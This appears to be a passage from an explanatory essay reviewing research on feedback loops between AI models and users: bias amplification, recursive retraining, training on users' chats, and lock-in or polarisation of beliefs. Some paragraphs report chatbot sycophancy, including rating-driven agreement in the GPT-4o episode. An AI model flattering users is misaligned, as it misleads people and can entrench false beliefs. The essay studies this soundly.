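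The formula assumes chatbots do not influence the people who write the fresh text. If those writers absorb a share c of the model's lean, the multiplier becomes f × c + (1 − f) × g. With c at 0.2, the lean in the first row settles at 0.136 instead of 0.107.

### People who learn from a biased system

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested both parts of this process, though not with language models. They briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers did so 65 per cent of the time, so its bias was 15 percentage points, about five times the 3-point bias in the answers it learned from.

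New participants then completed 300 trials, judging each set themselves before seeing the classifier's answer. They answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before the trials. During the trials, 56.3 per cent of their first answers were "more sad", reaching 61 per cent in the last block. People who saw other people's answers did not become more biased. An accurate AI system improved people's judgement, so working with AI does not always make people more biased.

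The fivefold amplification came from noise in the answers. When Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, it reproduced the 3 points, but when they used random labels with the same bias, it classified every set of faces as sad. If the inputs don't help predict the label, a classifier is most accurate when it always gives the more common one. A language model that always picks the most likely word can exaggerate a bias in the same way, but one that samples words in proportion to their probability need not. The experiment also tested only one round of the loop, since Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second classifier on the newly biased participants' answers.

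Later experiments have put people and models in the same network. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes one by Shiiku and colleagues in which model-only groups lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed groups balanced creativity and diversity better. Another, by Gaubert and colleagues, found preliminary evidence that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed networks. A bias can also spread without retraining. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) analyses a mathematical model in which an unchanging AI system rewrites the messages people send each other, and the effect of its bias grows as they exchange opinions.

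### Models retrained on their own text

In the experiments closest to the web route, researchers train a model, have it write new text, train the next model on that text, and repeat. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) did this with GPT-2 and 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Before this training, a classifier labelled 46.8 per cent of the model's articles right-leaning. After training on the balanced human articles, the figure was 53.7 per cent. It then rose as each model learned from the previous one's output, peaked at 67.6 per cent in the sixth generation and levelled off.

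This shows that a slant can grow without anyone adding slanted text, but the experiment's conditions favoured growth. After the first round, the models were trained on no new human-written articles, so f was zero. Wang and colleagues also generated text deterministically, so a small preference for one phrase over another could become a fixed choice. A remedy that worked when training began with balanced articles failed when it began with only centrist ones.

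In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) found similar growth in stereotypes about gender and occupation. They repeatedly trained a small model on professional biographies it had written. When the model continued the openings of human-written biographies, one measure of social bias doubled from 0.51 to 1.02 over five rounds. Another measure, the gap in how well the model recognised men's and women's occupations, rose from 13.2 to 19.4. When the model instead worked from a few examples, that gap rose at first but had fallen to 13.5 by the fifth round.

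Proskurina and colleagues emphasise that bias increased before the model's general performance deteriorated much. This was true in the first round, but by the fifth, the model's score on a general-knowledge test had fallen from 42 per cent to either 32 per cent or 25 per cent, depending on the method. Guessing would score 25 per cent. A developer would be unlikely to release such a model, so the later rounds are a poor guide to what would happen in practice.

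In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) added fresh human posts in each of 20 generations. With a collection of tweets, quality and diversity hardly changed when models wrote one sixteenth of the added text. The losses grew as that share rose to a half, then levelled off.

Kovač and colleagues also tested five mixtures of left-wing and right-wing tweets by American senators. Text from strongly left-wing or right-wing mixtures became more moderate over the generations. Neutral tweets became more common and extreme ones rarer. However, a moderate left-wing lean grew, and a moderate right-wing lean reversed. No single gain describes these results, because the models appear to have shifted the text towards their own political lean.

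All three teams used small models, with at most about two billion parameters, and people did not decide which outputs to publish in any of these chains. Such decisions could raise the gain if partisans published only the drafts that suit them, or lower it if editors cut the exaggerations. The teams measured slants and stereotypes rather than agreement with users, so even their clearest results do not show that this agreement would grow.

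For a more realistic test, researchers could train one model on a recent web crawl and another on the same crawl after replacing the pages that detectors flag as AI-generated with human-written pages on the same subjects. If model outputs on the web carry the bias into new models, the first model should agree with users more than the second does, once both have had the same later training.

### Companies that train on users' chats

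Most large developers now train on users' conversations by default. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that six large American developers all did so, and that some offered no way to opt out. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator User Privacy* (2025) listed Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu as training on users' inputs by default, with exceptions for Google's and OpenAI's business customers.

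Anthropic was the exception in that list, but it now trains on Claude conversations unless the user opts out, according to Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*. University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026) reports that if users don't opt out, the company keeps their data for up to five years instead of 30 days. Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot* found that Microsoft includes personal Copilot accounts by default but excludes work accounts, and that Meta gives Americans no simple way to opt out. Google is extending the practice beyond chatbots and will train by default on photos and other material that people upload through Search, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026).

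The effect on how much a model agrees with users depends on how a company uses the chats, which a policy permitting training may not specify. Users' own messages are new human-written text. Training a model to predict the chatbot's replies would mostly preserve any tendency to agree in those replies. Using ratings to decide which replies to reward could strengthen that tendency, as OpenAI believes thumbs-up data did in the GPT-4o episode.

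Whether agreement then compounds depends on where each round of training starts. In the earlier example of preference training, one round raised a model's rate of agreement from 50 to 88 per cent. If the company starts the next round from that trained model and users reward agreement just as much, the rate rises to 98 per cent. If it starts again from a base model that agrees half the time, the rate only reaches 88 per cent again. Users might also stop rewarding extra agreement, as Naveed and Fain's results suggest.

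### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a loop between a language model and its users could lock a whole population into false beliefs. In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone keeps taking new measurements, each with some error. People tell the AI what they believe, and it combines their beliefs and reports the result. They treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice.

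Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on a false value if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

and reaches the truth otherwise. Above the threshold, double counting multiplies everyone's confidence each time round, while new measurements add only a fixed amount, so early errors swamp later evidence. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough.

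This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because (N − 1) × λ₁ is the total weight the AI gives to all its users together. If the AI just averages their beliefs and that total is one, lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. They also note that fact-checking and sources of knowledge other than users work against lock-in.

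In one set of simulations, 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano played people who consulted an authority that could read everyone's beliefs. On all four topics, taken from a Reddit debating forum, opinions converged near one end of the scale. Some convergence was almost inevitable, since everyone consulted the same authority and nobody received new evidence. Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones. In *PRISM-X* (2026), sycophancy by the model and by real users reinforced each other from turn to turn, but with simulated users, the model became less sycophantic after the user became more so.

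Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the diversity of the concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend in diversity turned downwards each of the three times a new version of a model replaced the old one. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed towards less diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

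Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and do not know why the drops occurred. An update can change what people use a chatbot for without changing what they believe. People who raise fewer subjects may disagree about them as much as before. The loop requires new versions to learn from users' earlier chats, and the analysis does not show that they did.

### One view or two camps

Qiu and colleagues expect a population to converge on one view, whereas people who worry about echo chambers usually expect opposing camps to move further apart. A loss of diversity is evidence for convergence and, if anything, against polarization.

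The two routes also tend to produce different outcomes. Developers crawl much the same web, so text from one company's chatbot can enter its rivals' corpora too. The web route can therefore move all models in the same direction, but does little to widen the differences between them. A company's chats and ratings, by contrast, come only from its own users. If those users lean one way, its models could move away from other companies' models.

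Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, studied this second possibility. They draw on an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, in which Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned money. Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90 per cent Democrats and the other from one that was 90 per cent Republicans. Across three model families, the copies gave different answers to between 12 and 41 per cent of new survey questions on which the parties disagree. In every run, the differences matched the politics of the feedback on average.

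The researchers chose these conditions to make an effect visible. In the experiment with people, the difference in model choice between the parties was only 10 to 20 percentage points, much smaller than in a 90 to 10 split. With less intense training, two of the model families diverged on only 3 to 4 per cent of questions. Törnberg and colleagues also simulated 5,000 users who repeatedly chose among four models, each of which learned from its own users. Small initial differences grew under only some plausible settings. Nobody has yet tested whether such feedback produces differences large enough to affect which model people choose.

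The evidence so far weakly favours convergence. AI-written pages resemble each other more than human ones do, and most of the politically extreme mixtures in the experiment by Kovač and colleagues drifted towards neutral text even though fresh human posts kept being added. Burn-Murdoch's simulated conversations also pointed towards moderation. The evidence that camps drift apart comes from artificial audiences and strong training. Many simulated feedback loops, whether they converge or diverge, leave out new human text or the filtering that determines what a model learns from. Nobody has shown a bias compounding across generations of commercial models.

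Developers can prevent camps from forming by training models on feedback from all users, but this encourages convergence. When Törnberg and colleagues gradually replaced each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population, the share of questions on which two copies of a small model disagreed fell from 31.9 to 3.8 per cent. Both copies were then learning the average user's preferences, so any slant in those preferences would reach everyone.
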